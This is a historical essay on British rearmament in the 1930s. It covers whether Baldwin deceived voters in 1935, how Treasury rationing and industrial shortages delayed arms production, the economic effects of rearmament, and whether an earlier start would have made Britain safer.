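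Party agents and officials apparently advised Baldwin not to stress rearmament, and Giles finds that the Conservatives played it down as the campaign went on. Tom Jones, a former deputy secretary to the Cabinet and a close friend of Baldwin, wrote three days after the poll that Baldwin had proclaimed the need for arms "only very slowly, and with obvious reluctance". Jones meant this partly as praise, because he was glad Baldwin had avoided the *Daily Mail*'s enthusiasm for arming the nation to the teeth.

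The caution had some basis. Dunbabin (1975), *British Rearmament in the 1930s*, cites in a footnote David Butler's later calculation that the 1935 by-elections pointed to a Conservative lead over Labour of only about 4 per cent. The *Daily Express*, however, reported that observers expected a majority of at least 140 seats.

The two men did not disagree about the programme itself, so Chamberlain's campaign would have told voters more about rearmament but might not have increased it.

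Even Churchill backed Baldwin at this stage. At the Conservative conference in October he praised Baldwin as a statesman who had gathered more confidence and goodwill than anyone else he could recall, and he had told him privately that this standing was "indispensable to our safety". Churchill wanted a post in the government, so some of this may have been flattery. But Williamson thinks he also believed Baldwin was most likely to win a majority that would protect the arms programme from Labour, the Liberals and the peace movement.

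### What the opposition told voters

Labour's manifesto, as quoted in *Labour's Platform*, accused the government of giving lip service to the League while "planning vast and expensive rearmaments". The party promised to maintain the forces that League membership required, and to propose abolishing national air forces and creating an international air police. Among Labour's leading figures, Attlee ridiculed the need for a "tremendous and costly" programme, and Arthur Greenwood called Chamberlain "the merest scaremonger". Herbert Morrison said that Chamberlain would spend money on the means of death but not on the means of life.

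The Liberals objected to holding the election. In their manifesto, reported in *No Time for Election*, they argued that Britain's need for arms depended on whether the League succeeded against Italy, so the nation should not give anyone a five-year mandate on armaments while the outcome was unknown. Sir Herbert Samuel, their leader, said in a broadcast summarised in *Empire Defence* that the only real way to achieve security was general disarmament and an end to private profit from selling arms. The Independent Labour Party went further, and *Against Re-Armament* reports its "relentless opposition" on the ground that arms would use up money needed for social improvement.

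Labour's position was less inconsistent than its critics made out. Attlee had argued in March that the amount of defence a country needs depends on its foreign policy, and that a member of a strong League would need only its share of a common force. On this view, Labour MPs could vote against the service estimates to protest against the policy behind them, and they continued to do so until July 1937.

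By October 1935 Labour was demanding firm action against Italy, but the League had no forces of its own, and collective action in the Mediterranean that autumn depended on British warships. Yet George Hicks, a Labour MP, told the Commons that ordinary people understood that "increased armaments and collective peace" did not go together. Conservatives joked that their own policy was defence without defiance and Labour's was defiance without defence, a jibe Dunbabin thinks had some justification. Labour took years to resolve the problem. Cater (2022), in *Stand Fast for Peace & Freedom*, traces the party's movement from resisting all war in 1933, through renewed faith in the League, to accepting rearmament.

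Labour, the main opposition party, told the whole country during the campaign that Baldwin was planning to rearm, which makes it very hard to maintain that he hid rearmament from the voters. Williamson notes that everyone on the left, from Liberals to Communists, made it a leading theme, and candidates on both sides argued about it in their local newspapers. Some politicians who later accused Baldwin of concealing his policy had attacked him for it at the time.

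The same evidence is less favourable to Baldwin on the scale of rearmament. Labour said the programme would be vast, while Baldwin called such claims guesswork and promised no great armaments. Labour turned out to be nearer the truth, so voters who trusted Baldwin over Labour had a less accurate idea of how much rearmament to expect.

### The result

According to Giles's figures, the government won 431 of the 615 seats. The Conservatives had 387 of them, the Liberal Nationals 33, and National Labour and other supporters 11. Labour won 154 seats and the Liberals 21. More than 70 per cent of electors voted, and 53.6 per cent of those who voted chose the government's candidates.

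The government won a majority of 247, so it could have lost more than 120 seats and still controlled the Commons. It would probably still have won if it had campaigned more frankly about rearmament, though nobody could have known this in advance.

The result is doubtful evidence of what voters thought about rearmament. *The Times*'s handbook on the election reported general agreement that the international situation had played a very small part. Labour gave 14 of the 16 pages of its main pamphlet to domestic matters, and the government's manifesto was mostly about economic recovery, housing, pensions and schools. Giles argues that Labour politicians later exaggerated the importance of the League in the campaign to distract attention from their party's failings.

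### What did ministers already know?

The table sets what voters had heard by polling day beside the programme that ministers adopted early in 1936.

| | Told to voters by November 1935 | Adopted early in 1936 |
|---|---|---|
| Navy | Only three post-war capital ships; many obsolete cruisers; the fleet must be modernised | New battleships and 20 more cruisers |
| Air force | About 1,500 first-line aircraft by the spring of 1937 | More than 8,000 new aircraft over three years, with much larger reserves |
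| Army | Gaps to repair, with no numbers | Four more infantry battalions |
| Cost | No figure; opponents' estimates are "guesswork" | A little over £1,000 million in five years, agreed privately |

Baldwin had prepared voters fairly well for the naval programme, but not for the cost of rearmament. A thousand million pounds over five years comes to £200 million a year, about three-quarters more than Britain had spent on defence in 1934-35.

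Ministers did not have that figure during the campaign, because the advisers they had set to work in July did not report until November. Baldwin was telling the truth when he said that the government was still examining the question, but he had good reason to expect a large total. The Defence Requirements Committee had wanted about £71 million in 1934 just to repair the worst deficiencies, and ministers had since ordered two air programmes and a review meant to prepare Britain for a possible war with Germany.

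Ministers remained reticent after winning the election. In the White Paper of March 1936 they wrote that estimating the total cost "would be premature", and the American magazine Time wrote that the government was asking for "virtual carte blanche". Dunbabin points out that ministers also took care to stress how little the army would grow, and said its four new battalions were needed to police the Empire. Fear of the voters cannot fully explain this reticence, since no election was due for years. Ministers were also still revising the plans, and may have wanted to avoid an argument about money in Parliament.

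### Did Baldwin deceive the country?

The historian Tom Stannage revived the charge of deception in 1971, at the end of his article on the East Fulham by-election. According to Dunbabin, Stannage argued that Baldwin had deceived the country in 1935 about the need to rearm, and that the government's position on rearmament was essentially the same as Labour's. Henry Pelling, a leading historian of the Labour Party, accepted Stannage's account in 1972 in a review of a sympathetic biography of Baldwin.

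Dunbabin replied in 1975 that this was "over-simplified". He was especially struck that a historian as eminent as Pelling had accepted it uncritically. He also pointed out that "mandate" is a loose term, meaning that a party has put an issue before the voters, though not necessarily as the only issue at the election.

Labour and the government had real differences over rearmament, and they spent part of the campaign arguing heatedly about them. Labour wanted to abolish national air forces while the government was enlarging Britain's, and Labour MPs voted against the money. Stannage's second claim is understandable if one looks only at the parties' wording. Baldwin wanted arms "within the framework of the League", and Labour promised the forces that the League required, so a voter comparing those phrases might have seen little difference between them.

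Baldwin stated the need to rearm in March, in October and in the manifesto, and he threatened to leave office if voters refused him the power to act. By Dunbabin's definition, he had a mandate to rearm. The charge that he deceived voters is stronger if limited to the size of the programme. He had no total to conceal, but he could have told the Peace Society that the programme would be large and that he did not yet know how large. Instead he chose to reassure them, and what he said was misleading even if he believed it at the time.

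### Does a government need a mandate to arm?

The dispute over Baldwin became a standard problem in books on the British constitution. Harold Laski, a political scientist at the London School of Economics and a Labour intellectual, took up the hostile version of the 1936 speech in 1938, and Ivor Jennings repeated it in a constitutional textbook finished during the Battle of Britain. Williamson assumes that neither had read the whole speech. But the principle behind their criticism, that leaders who know of a danger must tell the voters even if it means losing office, does not depend on the speech.

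The best reason for this principle is that voters cannot judge a danger that only ministers know about from secret reports. A party that keeps quiet about such a danger to stay in power takes the decision away from voters.

The principle is harder to apply to 1933-35, because ministers knew that Germany was rearming but were unsure how fast, and some of the alarming figures in circulation were wrong. Candour could also do damage abroad, as Attlee complained when the White Paper offended Germany just before the Berlin visit. At home, the consequences of candour might have extended beyond the governing party. If Baldwin had lost to Labour, Britain would have had a government pledged to propose abolishing its air force. That is a serious consideration, but it should be treated with caution, since almost any governing party can persuade itself that the country would be unsafe under its opponents.

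Baldwin's answer in 1936, that arming without a mandate would have defeated its own purpose, makes most sense if rearmament depended on public consent, and to some extent it did. A government can order aircraft on its own authority, but a five-year programme needs taxpayers, recruits and skilled workers, and the next Parliament can cancel it. The army was already short of men in 1935. Attlee told the Commons that the War Office, the army's ministry, attributed this partly to peace sentiment and partly to the poor health of would-be recruits.

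The government's conduct weakens the argument. It enlarged the air force twice before the election without consulting the voters, and this did not split the country. Ministers did not consult the voters in 1937 either, when the cost of the programme grew by nearly half. If the 1935 vote gave them enough authority for that increase, it is hard to see why they needed an election before ordering machine tools.

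Baldwin argued that rearmament depended on voters' consent, so it mattered what they thought they were consenting to, and his campaign did not make that clear. Attlee was not impartial when he later complained of betrayal, but Baldwin had made the complaint easy by asking for arms in the League's name and promising that they would not be great. The campaign Chamberlain proposed might have won fewer seats, but it would have given the government a better answer to the charge of betrayal.

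## How much of the delay came from the Treasury and from industry?

When ministers cut the first rearmament programme in 1934, they argued mostly about money and strategy, though Baldwin blamed the voters for Britain's late start. The Treasury kept limiting the services' spending until 1938, and in some fields until 1939. Industry also limited rearmament, and these limits were tighter than necessary because the government would not let arms orders disrupt ordinary trade.

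### The programme of 1934

The Defence Requirements Committee reported to ministers at the end of February 1934. It named Germany as the main long-term danger and asked for an army that could send a small force to the Continent. International School History's *The Ten Year Rule* explains that the committee wanted this force because German bombers could reach the industrial Midlands and the North from airfields in the Low Countries. For the air force, the committee wanted little more than the 52 home squadrons that the government had approved in 1923 but never completed.

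The official history puts the cost at about £71 million of capital spending over five years, while other historians put it at £76 million (more exactly, a little under £77 million). Neither total includes new warships. The higher figure is better for measuring what ministers changed, because accounts of Chamberlain's revision start from it and break it down by service. Starting from £71 million would make the cut about 30 per cent instead of 35.

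The table shows the figures historians usually quote, rounded to the nearest million pounds.

| Service | Committee's request | Share | Chamberlain's revision, June 1934 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 40 | 52% | 19 | 38% |
| Navy | 21 | 27% | 13 | 26% |
| Air force | 16 | 21% | 18 | 36% |
| Total | 77 | 100% | 50 | 100% |

Ministers settled on a programme close to Chamberlain's, with about £20 million for the army. The air force was the only service to gain. It received more than a third of the new money, well above its usual share of about 15 per cent of the defence budget.

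The ministers' committee finished its report on 31 July (King's Collections' *Copy extracts from government reports, [1933-1934], on Imperial defence policy*), but Baldwin had already announced the 41 new air force squadrons to the Commons on 19 July. According to Hansard (1934), 33 of them were for home defence, which would raise the home force from 42 squadrons to 75. The rest would serve overseas or with the fleet.

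Sir Herbert Samuel and Churchill both asked for more detail, including the cost, and Churchill also wanted a timetable. Baldwin promised to see what he could do. He said the pace would depend on "various considerations, including finance", and he hoped to avoid "an unmanageable addition to the Estimates" in any one year. He blamed the gaps in the forces' equipment on "financial stringency and the discussions on disarmament". He did not mention the voters, but even if he feared them, he could hardly have said so in the Commons.

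### Money, strategy and voters

Chamberlain thought the country could not afford the full programme, although it would have cost only about £15 million a year on average. In his budget of April 1934, while ministers were considering the committee's report, he cut the standard rate of income tax from 5s to 4s 6d in the pound (from 25 to 22.5 per cent). This cost the Treasury more than £20 million a year, so keeping the old rate would have paid for the whole programme.

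He made the cut because the government had raised income tax in the emergency of 1931 and he expected lower taxes to help the recovery. New equipment would also need men and upkeep after the five years were over. But the money was available, and he preferred to give it back to taxpayers. Taxpayers were also voters, so this financial choice had an electoral side, though a very different one from the fear of pacifism that Baldwin described.

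Strategy did more to decide where the cuts fell. Chamberlain wanted to deter Germany rather than fight it, and believed that an air force would do this more cheaply than an army. Peter Bell (1996), in *Disarmament, Security and Defence Requirements*, finds that Chamberlain began to impose this view on the Cabinet in March and April 1934. News from Tokyo helped him because it suggested that Britain could improve relations with Japan, in which case naval rearmament could wait. Gibbs also thinks that Chamberlain shaped defence policy sooner than one would expect of a chancellor, and that Baldwin had less influence on it than his biographers suggest. But Gibbs thinks both men "swam with a very strong tide", and does not accept that either of them bullied or duped the Cabinet or the country.

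When ministers discussed public opinion in 1934, they considered people's fear of bombing as well as their wish for disarmament. Chamberlain argued that the public would accept spending on the air force more readily than spending on an army to fight in Europe, which would remind them of the trenches. He was probably right, but he was also using public opinion to support a saving he wanted on other grounds. As chancellor he wanted a smaller total, and the army's part of the programme was by far the most expensive.

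Ministers increased the number of squadrons, which Baldwin announced in Parliament, and cut the army's equipment and stores, which few people outside the War Office would have noticed. If they had been cutting mainly to avoid alarming voters, they would probably have cut the parts of the programme that voters would notice. *Early Replacement, 1934-1938* describes the first air schemes as partly meant to reassure the public about Baldwin's promise of parity. So public opinion in 1934 pushed ministers towards an air force that looked strong, at the expense of reserves and of the army.

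The secret planning of arms production offers better evidence for Baldwin's account. In *Planning and Profits*, a study of naval arms manufacture, Miller (2015) argues that two things held this work back until the second half of 1934. The country was still recovering from the slump, and ministers feared that seeming to abandon disarmament would provoke a public backlash and foreign suspicion. They were willing to let officials plan as long as the plans stayed secret and cost little. Miller thinks that fear of an outcry and fear of economic collapse both continued to hamper defence planning after that. He does not compare their effects, and his evidence comes mostly from the supply committees, not from ministers' electoral calculations.

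### Balanced budgets and borrowing

The National Government had come to power to balance the budget. Within weeks, Crafts records, it announced cuts of £5 million in defence spending and another £3.6 million in the services' pay and pensions. Most politicians and officials believed that government extravagance had worsened the crisis. Keynes's *General Theory*, the classic argument for public spending and borrowing in a slump, did not appear until 1936.

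Under a balanced budget, each extra pound for defence had to come from higher taxes, economic growth or another department. This gave the chancellor great power over rearmament. The services sent their estimates every year to the Treasury, whose officials questioned individual items before ministers saw the total. Even in May 1935, after Hitler's claim of air parity, the immediate extra money voted for the air force was £1 million.

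By 1936 the programme cost more than Chamberlain was willing to raise in taxes, and he told the Commons in his budget speech that he intended to borrow. In February 1937 he asked for the power to do so. Hansard records that he agreed with Attlee that a loan on this scale was unprecedented in peacetime. The nearest parallel was a series of loans for naval and military works between 1895 and 1905, which totalled less than £45 million.

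Chamberlain told the House that a programme of £1,500 million over five years would cost an average of £300 million a year. Loans of £400 million would cover £80 million a year, leaving £220 million to come from revenue. Since defence was costing £188 million that year, taxpayers would have to find another £32 million a year. Without the loans they would have to find £112 million, which he said would "cripple our resources".

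He kept the loans close to the old rules. Parliament had to approve each year's estimates before the services could spend any borrowed money. After five years the service departments would start repaying the loans from their own budgets, over 30 years at 3 per cent interest. This protected the Treasury against endless borrowing, but it would leave the forces with less to spend in the 1940s.

Labour objected partly on grounds of fairness. The party had lost office in 1931 after borrowing about £100 million to keep the unemployment insurance fund going, and Conservatives had attacked it for this. Chamberlain replied that Labour had borrowed without a plan for repayment. The difference was real, but he had still accepted that a government could borrow for a purpose it thought urgent enough, and from then on the argument was about how much.

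### A tax on profits

In April 1937, in his last budget, Chamberlain raised income tax by threepence in the pound and proposed a new tax, the National Defence Contribution. Firms making more than £2,000 a year would pay a share of any growth in their profits since the middle of the decade, with the rate rising to a third for the most profitable. He expected the tax to raise little at first but £20 million or more in a full year. He thought business should contribute to the cost of rearmament because rearmament was helping to create the profits. The arms programme also needed the co-operation of trade unions, and he hoped the tax would reassure them that employers were not getting rich from rearmament.

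Share prices fell, and the City, the main employers' organisation and many Conservative MPs protested. They said the tax was complicated and would punish firms that had only just recovered from the slump, because their profits in the base years had been unusually low. Churchill also urged Chamberlain to drop it, and Chamberlain withdrew it on 1 June, a few days after becoming prime minister. Sir John Simon, the new chancellor, replaced it with a flat tax of 5 per cent on company profits, which he expected to raise about £25 million a year.

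The government retreated within six weeks under political pressure from investors and its own supporters, who wanted Britain to rearm but disliked how the government was asking them to pay for it. The armed forces lost little, because the replacement tax was expected to raise at least as much. The episode probably made ministers more cautious about the much larger taxes that a faster programme would have needed.

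### Rationing the services

The £1,500 million estimate was soon out of date because the services kept adding new items. In his final weeks as chancellor, Chamberlain began a review of the whole programme. He wanted ministers to decide how much the country could afford over five years and then divide it among the services, instead of adding up what each service said it needed, as they usually did. Historians call this rationing. Inskip, the Minister for the Co-ordination of Defence, carried out the review and reported in December 1937 and February 1938.

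Inskip gave the Treasury's doctrine its best-known form in the December report. Price (1998), in *A Different Kind of Nation*, quotes his statement that economic stability could "properly be regarded as a fourth arm in defence", alongside the navy, army and air force. The reasoning was that Germany might win a short war because it would start with larger forces, but in a long war Britain could use its navy, its Empire and its credit to buy food and raw materials abroad and outlast Germany. Britain would lose this advantage if it exhausted its credit before the war. Inskip added that a stable economy helped to deter Germany, whereas visible strain would encourage it.

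The argument was partly sound, since Britain did depend on imports. But it depended on Britain and its allies surviving the opening of the war, which the three armed services had to ensure. It also gave no guide to how much spending was too much.

Inskip's second report, the UK Cabinet's *Defence Expenditure in Future Years* (1938), shows how he set a limit on defence spending. The figures below cover the five financial years from April 1937.

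| Estimate or limit | £ million |
|---|---|
| Programme announced to Parliament, February 1937 | 1,500 |
| Existing programmes, as forecast in October 1937 | 1,605 |
| Larger programmes the services wanted, October 1937 | 1,884 |
| Services' revised forecasts, February 1938 | 1,926 to 1,968 |
| Inskip's proposed limit for all defence | 1,650 |
| Part of that limit available to the three services | 1,570 |

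The Cabinet had asked the services for forecasts that would bring the total down to £1,500 million, but they submitted forecasts of nearly £2,000 million. Much of the increase came from higher prices and wages and from new items. The Treasury thought that, if trade stayed good, existing taxes and the £400 million of loans could pay for between £1,600 million and £1,650 million. Inskip took the top of that range and subtracted £84 million for interest and civil defence. He warned that keeping up the enlarged forces after 1942 would cost about £255 million a year, when the Treasury expected to have only about £200 million.

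Rationing made ministers choose between the services. Inskip put the defence of Britain against air attack first, then the protection of its trade routes, then the defence of the Empire, and last an army to help allies in Europe. The Air Ministry had asked for 532 fighters and 1,442 bombers at home, at a cost of £650 million. Its reduced plan, Scheme K, kept all the fighters and their reserves but cut the bombers to 1,350, with reserves for about nine weeks of war instead of sixteen, which lowered the cost to £567.5 million.

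The ministry expected Germany to have 1,350 bombers by the summer of 1938, and Britain would not have that many, with full crews and reserves, until 1941. In practice the government was giving up Baldwin's promise of parity, at least in bombers.

The army had planned to land four infantry divisions and a mobile division on the Continent within about 15 days. It now planned to have two infantry divisions and the mobile division ready to leave in 21 days, probably for Egypt, with two more infantry divisions to follow. The change saved only about £14 million, because a desert campaign so far from home needed a lot of transport. Extra anti-aircraft guns and better barracks cost more than the army had saved.

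Inskip admitted that the limit would not give Britain adequate defences. He wrote that the country could not, in peacetime, prepare properly to defend the Empire against "three major Powers in three different theatres of war", meaning Germany, Italy and Japan. He therefore proposed reducing the number of Britain's potential enemies. When the Cabinet approved his first report in December 1937, it noted that the limits of finance "place a heavy burden on diplomacy" and that this made it desirable to follow up Lord Halifax's recent talks with Hitler. Financial policy was thus one argument for appeasement, though Chamberlain would have wanted an agreement with Germany in any case.

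### Skilled labour, machine tools and new aircraft

Industrial capacity would have limited rearmament even with more money. Inskip named skilled labour as the main industrial limit, along with armour plate and optical instruments such as gunsights. Skilled men were scarce despite high unemployment. Middleton (1981), in *Fiscal policy and economic management in the 1930s*, puts unemployment at 1.8 million in 1937 but stresses that it was spread unevenly across industries and regions. An unemployed miner in South Wales, for example, could not set up a lathe in a Coventry engine factory. Firms partly eased the shortage by what Inskip called "de-skilling", dividing a craftsman's job into simpler tasks that others could learn quickly.

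Factories and machine tools were also scarce, partly because Britain had ordered so few arms in the 1920s. Shipbuilders had set up a company, backed by a large Bank of England loan, to buy and close surplus yards. Its head, Sir James Lithgow, was also one of three industrialists who secretly advised the government's supply planners. In 1934 he arranged for the Walker yard to be kept in reserve instead of scrapped. Miller thinks he did so because the planners had told him how short of capacity Britain would be in a war, information he could not share with his colleagues. Meanwhile, the firms that built warships were fixing prices through a cartel, so the navy got less for its money.

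Miller judges that the supply planners did fairly well with the means they had, and blames the Cabinet for acting too late on their advice about bottlenecks. He also points to Sir Warren Fisher of the Treasury, who insisted in 1933 that the Defence Requirements Committee settle which country was the greatest danger before it drew up a programme. This was sensible for choosing weapons, since a war with Japan would need different ones from a war with Germany. But both wars would need machine tools, and ministers could have started on those while they were still arguing about the enemy.

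Aircraft were a special case, because designs were changing so fast. In 1934 and 1935 firms were developing all-metal, high-speed monoplanes to replace biplanes. *Early Replacement, 1934-1938* explains that the Air Staff did not want to fill its squadrons with machines that would soon be out of date. After the government approved Scheme F in 1936, the new types still took years to reach the squadrons. In the spring of 1938 the Spitfire was not yet in production, and the Hurricane was only just entering service. More money in 1934 would therefore have bought mostly obsolescent aircraft, though it could also have paid for factories and training workers.

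Ministers made these shortages worse by protecting normal trade. They feared that arms orders would take workers and materials from exporters and damage the recovery. In 1936 they delayed completion of Scheme F by six months to avoid dislocating industry. In the autumn of 1937 Inskip reminded the Chiefs of Staff that rearmament must not interfere with normal trade, although he hinted that the rule might have to change. The air minister did not ask the Cabinet to let arms orders take priority over some civilian work until March 1938. The official historian notes that nobody had measured how much disturbance a larger programme would cause, or taken the unemployed into account. In his view, industrial limits looked impossible to overcome in 1935 because the government was not yet thinking about war, and it overcame them once it began to do so.

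### Which limit mattered most?

If money was the main limit on rearmament, the services should have spent all that Parliament voted them, though this is only a rough test. The estimates for 1937-38 came to £278 million, and the services spent about £262 million. George Peden, who examined how the Treasury used its power over the services in *The influence of the treasury on British rearmament, 1932-1939* (1976) and a later book, notes that after 1935 even the army, whose funds were rationed most severely, could not spend its whole allowance because of production delays.

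Inskip relied on this in February 1938. The estimates for the coming year were about £345 million, and he thought industry could not usefully absorb much more without "war measures of compulsion", which would be "most difficult politically". He could therefore set a five-year spending limit and still tell the Cabinet that the services could do as much in the next two years as industry allowed. The limit would begin to restrict the services in 1940 and 1941.

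There are two problems with this. First, Inskip measured the limit "on present lines", with normal trade still protected, and he set it too low. The services spent £382.5 million in 1938-39, after the government had relaxed its restraints but without most of the compulsion he had feared. Second, a manufacturer will not build a factory for orders that may stop in two years, so a limit on spending in 1941 could reduce the number of machines firms installed in 1938.

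On 12 March 1938, the day German troops entered Austria, the air minister, Lord Swinton, asked the Cabinet to accept a larger programme as a long-term aim so that industry could start expanding. Simon resisted at first, arguing that Britain could not reach such figures unless it turned itself into "a different kind of nation", since Germany had got rid of its war debt and had poorer social services. But the Air Ministry was also finding that the aircraft firms could make no more than it had already ordered. By the time ministers were ready to spend freely on aircraft, they had missed the years in which they could have enlarged the industry cheaply.

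In 1934 and 1935 the Treasury and the hope of disarmament held back orders, though larger aircraft orders would have helped less than they might have because the designs were immature. From 1936 to early 1938 industry was often the immediate obstacle, partly because of financial limits and the rule against disrupting normal trade. After that, production was the main limit on the air force, while financial limits continued to restrict the army until the spring of 1939.

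### What did rearmament do for the economy?

Chamberlain feared that heavy spending on arms would set back the economic recovery. Crafts and Mills have tested how rearmament affected output. Economists measure such effects with a multiplier, the amount by which national output rises for each extra pound the government spends. Public spending increases private activity too if the multiplier is above one, but if it is below one, output still rises while some private spending is displaced.

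Measuring the multiplier for the 1930s is difficult because firms could react to rearmament before the government had spent the money. Crafts and Mills therefore used weekly issues of *The Economist* to estimate how much defence spending the public expected over the next five years, and tracked how output responded when those expectations changed. They estimated a multiplier between 0.5 and 0.8, lower than the range of about 1.2 to 2.5 in earlier studies.

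Even so, Crafts and Mills estimate that rearmament accounted for roughly 30 per cent of the growth in output since 1932, and that without it output in 1938 would have been about 7 per cent lower. The effect was large because firms were preparing for very large orders. Of the 27 aircraft manufacturers that first sold shares to the public between the wars, 20 did so between the summer of 1934 and the summer of 1936, when defence spending had hardly begun to rise. Crafts and Mills admit that dating and measuring people's expectations involves guesswork, especially in the years of fastest growth.

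These results partly support both sides of the argument about the Treasury. Its officials believed that the multiplier was positive but below one, and on this estimate they were right. Arms spending displaced some civilian spending, and consumers seem to have bought less when they expected higher defence costs. But rearmament helped the recovery overall, so Chamberlain was wrong if he thought that rearming on the scale Britain undertook would damage output. The results do not show what a much larger programme would have done, particularly to the balance of payments, because arms factories needed imported materials and used workers who could have been making goods for export.

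### Could Britain have afforded more?

The historian Robert Shay argued in 1977 that financial policy held defence back. He held that ministers put business confidence and economic stability ahead of the forces' needs, and that the rationing of defence spending kept the services below the level their own advisers thought safe. The figures for Scheme K support his argument, since the Air Ministry cut its reserves to fit the budget, not because it thought the danger had lessened.

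Peden is kinder to the Treasury. He thinks it forced ministers and service chiefs to set priorities, and that they did so fairly well. The three services tended to add their demands together, and without a limit they would have competed for the same workers and machine tools. Treasury pressure helped to put fighters and radar ahead of an army that could not have been ready for years. Some in the services accepted the need to choose. RUSI's *Problems of Setting Strategic Priorities* reports that Sir Ernle Chatfield, the professional head of the navy and chairman of the Chiefs of Staff, thought Britain could not afford both the army the War Office wanted and the navy and air force it needed. But Chatfield was not neutral, since the navy stood to gain from a smaller army.

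Shay and Peden partly answer different questions, since the Treasury may have both improved how the money was spent and kept the total too small. It set priorities better in 1937 and 1938 than in 1934, when Chamberlain favoured squadrons with few reserves.

The political scientist Steven Lobell gives a strategic explanation for the same choices. He argues that states arm against the parts of a rival's power that threaten them most, rather than against its power as a whole. For Britain these were the German air force and the Japanese and Italian navies, and it paid much less attention to the German army. This fits Inskip's order of priorities well, but it fits less well with 1934, when Chamberlain cut the navy's programme by more than a third in the hope that Japan would become friendlier. The German army and air force were also harder to separate than Lobell's account suggests, as the Defence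 Requirements Committee had pointed out when it worried about airfields in the Low Countries. Lobell accepts that Britain's finances were tight, so his theory explains how ministers divided the money better than it explains the total.

Price denies that economic necessity fixed the total. He argues that Britain was in a strong position after it left the gold standard in 1931 and began to favour trade within the Empire. In his view, ministers and officials who wanted a return to freer trade, encouraged by the United States, exaggerated the country's weakness. Above all, they refused to introduce exchange controls, which would have stopped people from moving money freely out of Britain.

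His best evidence is the fall in the reserves. Between March 1938 and August 1939 Britain lost more than £400 million in gold and foreign currency, much of it spent on supporting the pound. That was as much as Parliament had agreed in 1937 to borrow for defence. Ministers had limited arms spending to preserve Britain's financial strength for a long war, then used up much of it before the war began. The government brought in exchange controls as soon as war broke out.

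Gold sold to support the pound was not money that the Treasury could otherwise have given to the army, and the heavy losses suggest that foreign confidence was as fragile as officials feared. R. A. C. Parker, one of the historians Price criticises, held that borrowing could not have increased the real resources available for arms. Price answers this best for the period before 1938, when Britain still had idle workers and time to train them. He is less persuasive about the costs of exchange controls, which could have disrupted trade and offended the United States, whose help Britain would need in a long war. But he does show that the limits on rearmament depended on how ministers chose to run the economy, and that they could have chosen differently whatever voters thought of rearmament.

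In the Council on Geostrategy paper *Lessons from the 1930s*, Paul Mason uses the case against the Treasury's limits to argue that fiscal rules, the limits modern governments place on their own borrowing, should not hold back British defence spending today. The paper is advocacy and draws on the side of the debate that supports its case. The 1930s support the view that a government can borrow for defence without ruining the economy. But the services left money unspent in 1937-38, which suggests that relaxing a fiscal rule does not produce weapons quickly unless someone has already paid for the factories and trained the workers.

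## Would starting earlier have left Britain safer?

An earlier start would probably have left Britain safer, but how much safer would have depended on what the government bought. Larger aircraft orders in 1934 would mostly have produced biplanes that were out of date by the Munich crisis. Earlier spending on factories, anti-aircraft guns and training would have kept its value. It is much less certain that a stronger Britain would have deterred Hitler or saved France in 1940.

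### Britain's forces at Munich and at the outbreak of war

The table compares Britain's readiness in 1938, when it came close to war, and in 1939, when it entered one. Most of the figures come from Engelsberg Ideas. The 1938 radar entry shows what the Air Ministry had planned, according to *Disarmament and Rearmament*. The number of divisions for 1939 comes from *The Appeasement Puzzle and Competition Neglect* (Pischedda, 2022).

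| | September 1938 | September 1939 |
|---|---|---|
| Fighter squadrons for home defence | 26 | 39 |
| Squadrons with the most modern fighters | 6 | 26 |
| Radar | Five stations due to be ready, out of about 20 planned | Coastal chain working |
| Army for France | 2 divisions, about 40,000 men | 4 divisions; more than 150,000 men across the Channel by early October |
| Monthly aircraft output | Below Germany's | Above Germany's for the first time |

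British factories made nearly four times as many military aircraft in the first half of 1939 as in the first half of 1938. The aircraft workforce doubled in the year to June 1939. At the time of Munich, only about half of the air force's bombers could fly because parts were short.

Anti-aircraft guns took longer. In 1936 the whole country had about 60 usable guns and 120 searchlights. Early in 1937 a committee designed an "ideal" air defence, ignoring limits on supply, and asked for 1,264 heavy guns, 4,700 searchlights and 45 fighter squadrons. The War Office thought it impossible to supply the guns and searchlights before 1941. When Britain went to war, it had six fewer fighter squadrons than the committee had asked for and still lacked many of the guns.

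### Would earlier aircraft have been any use?

All the air force's fighters in 1936 were biplanes. Its planned bombers were even poorer value. Scheme C, the 1935 programme, provided for 70 bomber squadrons at home. Thirty of them were to fly light bombers such as the Hind, which had a normal range of 430 miles and could not reach worthwhile targets in Germany from British airfields. Another 20 squadrons could have reached the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, but not Berlin. No satisfactory aircraft yet existed for the 18 squadrons of medium bombers.

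Even the orders of 1936 included a poor choice, the Fairey Battle. The government picked this single-engined bomber partly because it expected the plane to be easy to build. Squadrons flying the Battle suffered heavy casualties in France in 1940.

Extra money in 1934 would probably also have gone mostly to bombers, but in the summer of 1940 Britain needed fighters. Scheme A planned for 500 bombers and 336 fighters, and Scheme C for two bomber squadrons to every fighter squadron. The Air Staff believed that in the long run only attack could win control of the air. Ministers gave fighters priority only in the winter of 1937-38, when the Treasury was forcing them to choose.

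More money could not have brought radar forward by much either. Robert Watson-Watt, a government scientist, first showed in February 1935 that an aircraft reflected radio waves strongly enough for a receiver to detect it. He used the beam of an ordinary radio station at Daventry and an improvised receiver six miles away, and picked up echoes at up to eight miles. Funding followed quickly, and by July his team was detecting aircraft at 25 miles or more. The official historian thinks it would have been extremely hard to find enough trained researchers to go faster in every area, "even if money and foresight had been unlimited".

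The Air Ministry missed one chance to get the right aircraft sooner. In the spring of 1935 one of its officers, Squadron Leader Sorley, inspected full-size models of the future Spitfire and Hurricane. He urged his superiors to prepare for production before anyone had tested a prototype, so that squadrons could start receiving the fighters in 1936. They declined, and the aircraft reached squadrons about two years later than he had hoped. Sorley's timetable was probably optimistic, and building an untested design is risky. But getting the fighters even one year earlier would probably have given Britain many more modern fighter squadrons than the six it had at the time of Munich.

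### Factories, guns and trained men

The objection about obsolete aircraft does not apply to most of what a government needs before it can mass-produce aircraft. Many machine tools can make parts for more than one design, and a trained pilot can learn to fly a new type.

The government had planned to wait for war before setting up "shadow factories", in which car manufacturers would make aircraft and engines. In February 1936 it decided to start at once, and aircraft output rose steeply in 1938 and 1939. The shadow factories were only one cause of that rise, but the timing suggests that they took two or three years to produce results. Factories begun in 1934 could therefore have been working by 1937, in time to make the new fighters as soon as the designs were ready.

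The same applies to people and stores. The air force did not create its Volunteer Reserve, which trained civilians as reserve pilots, until the summer of 1936, and training began the following spring. Scheme C set aside £1.2 million for reserves of aircraft, compared with £50 million in Scheme F a year later.

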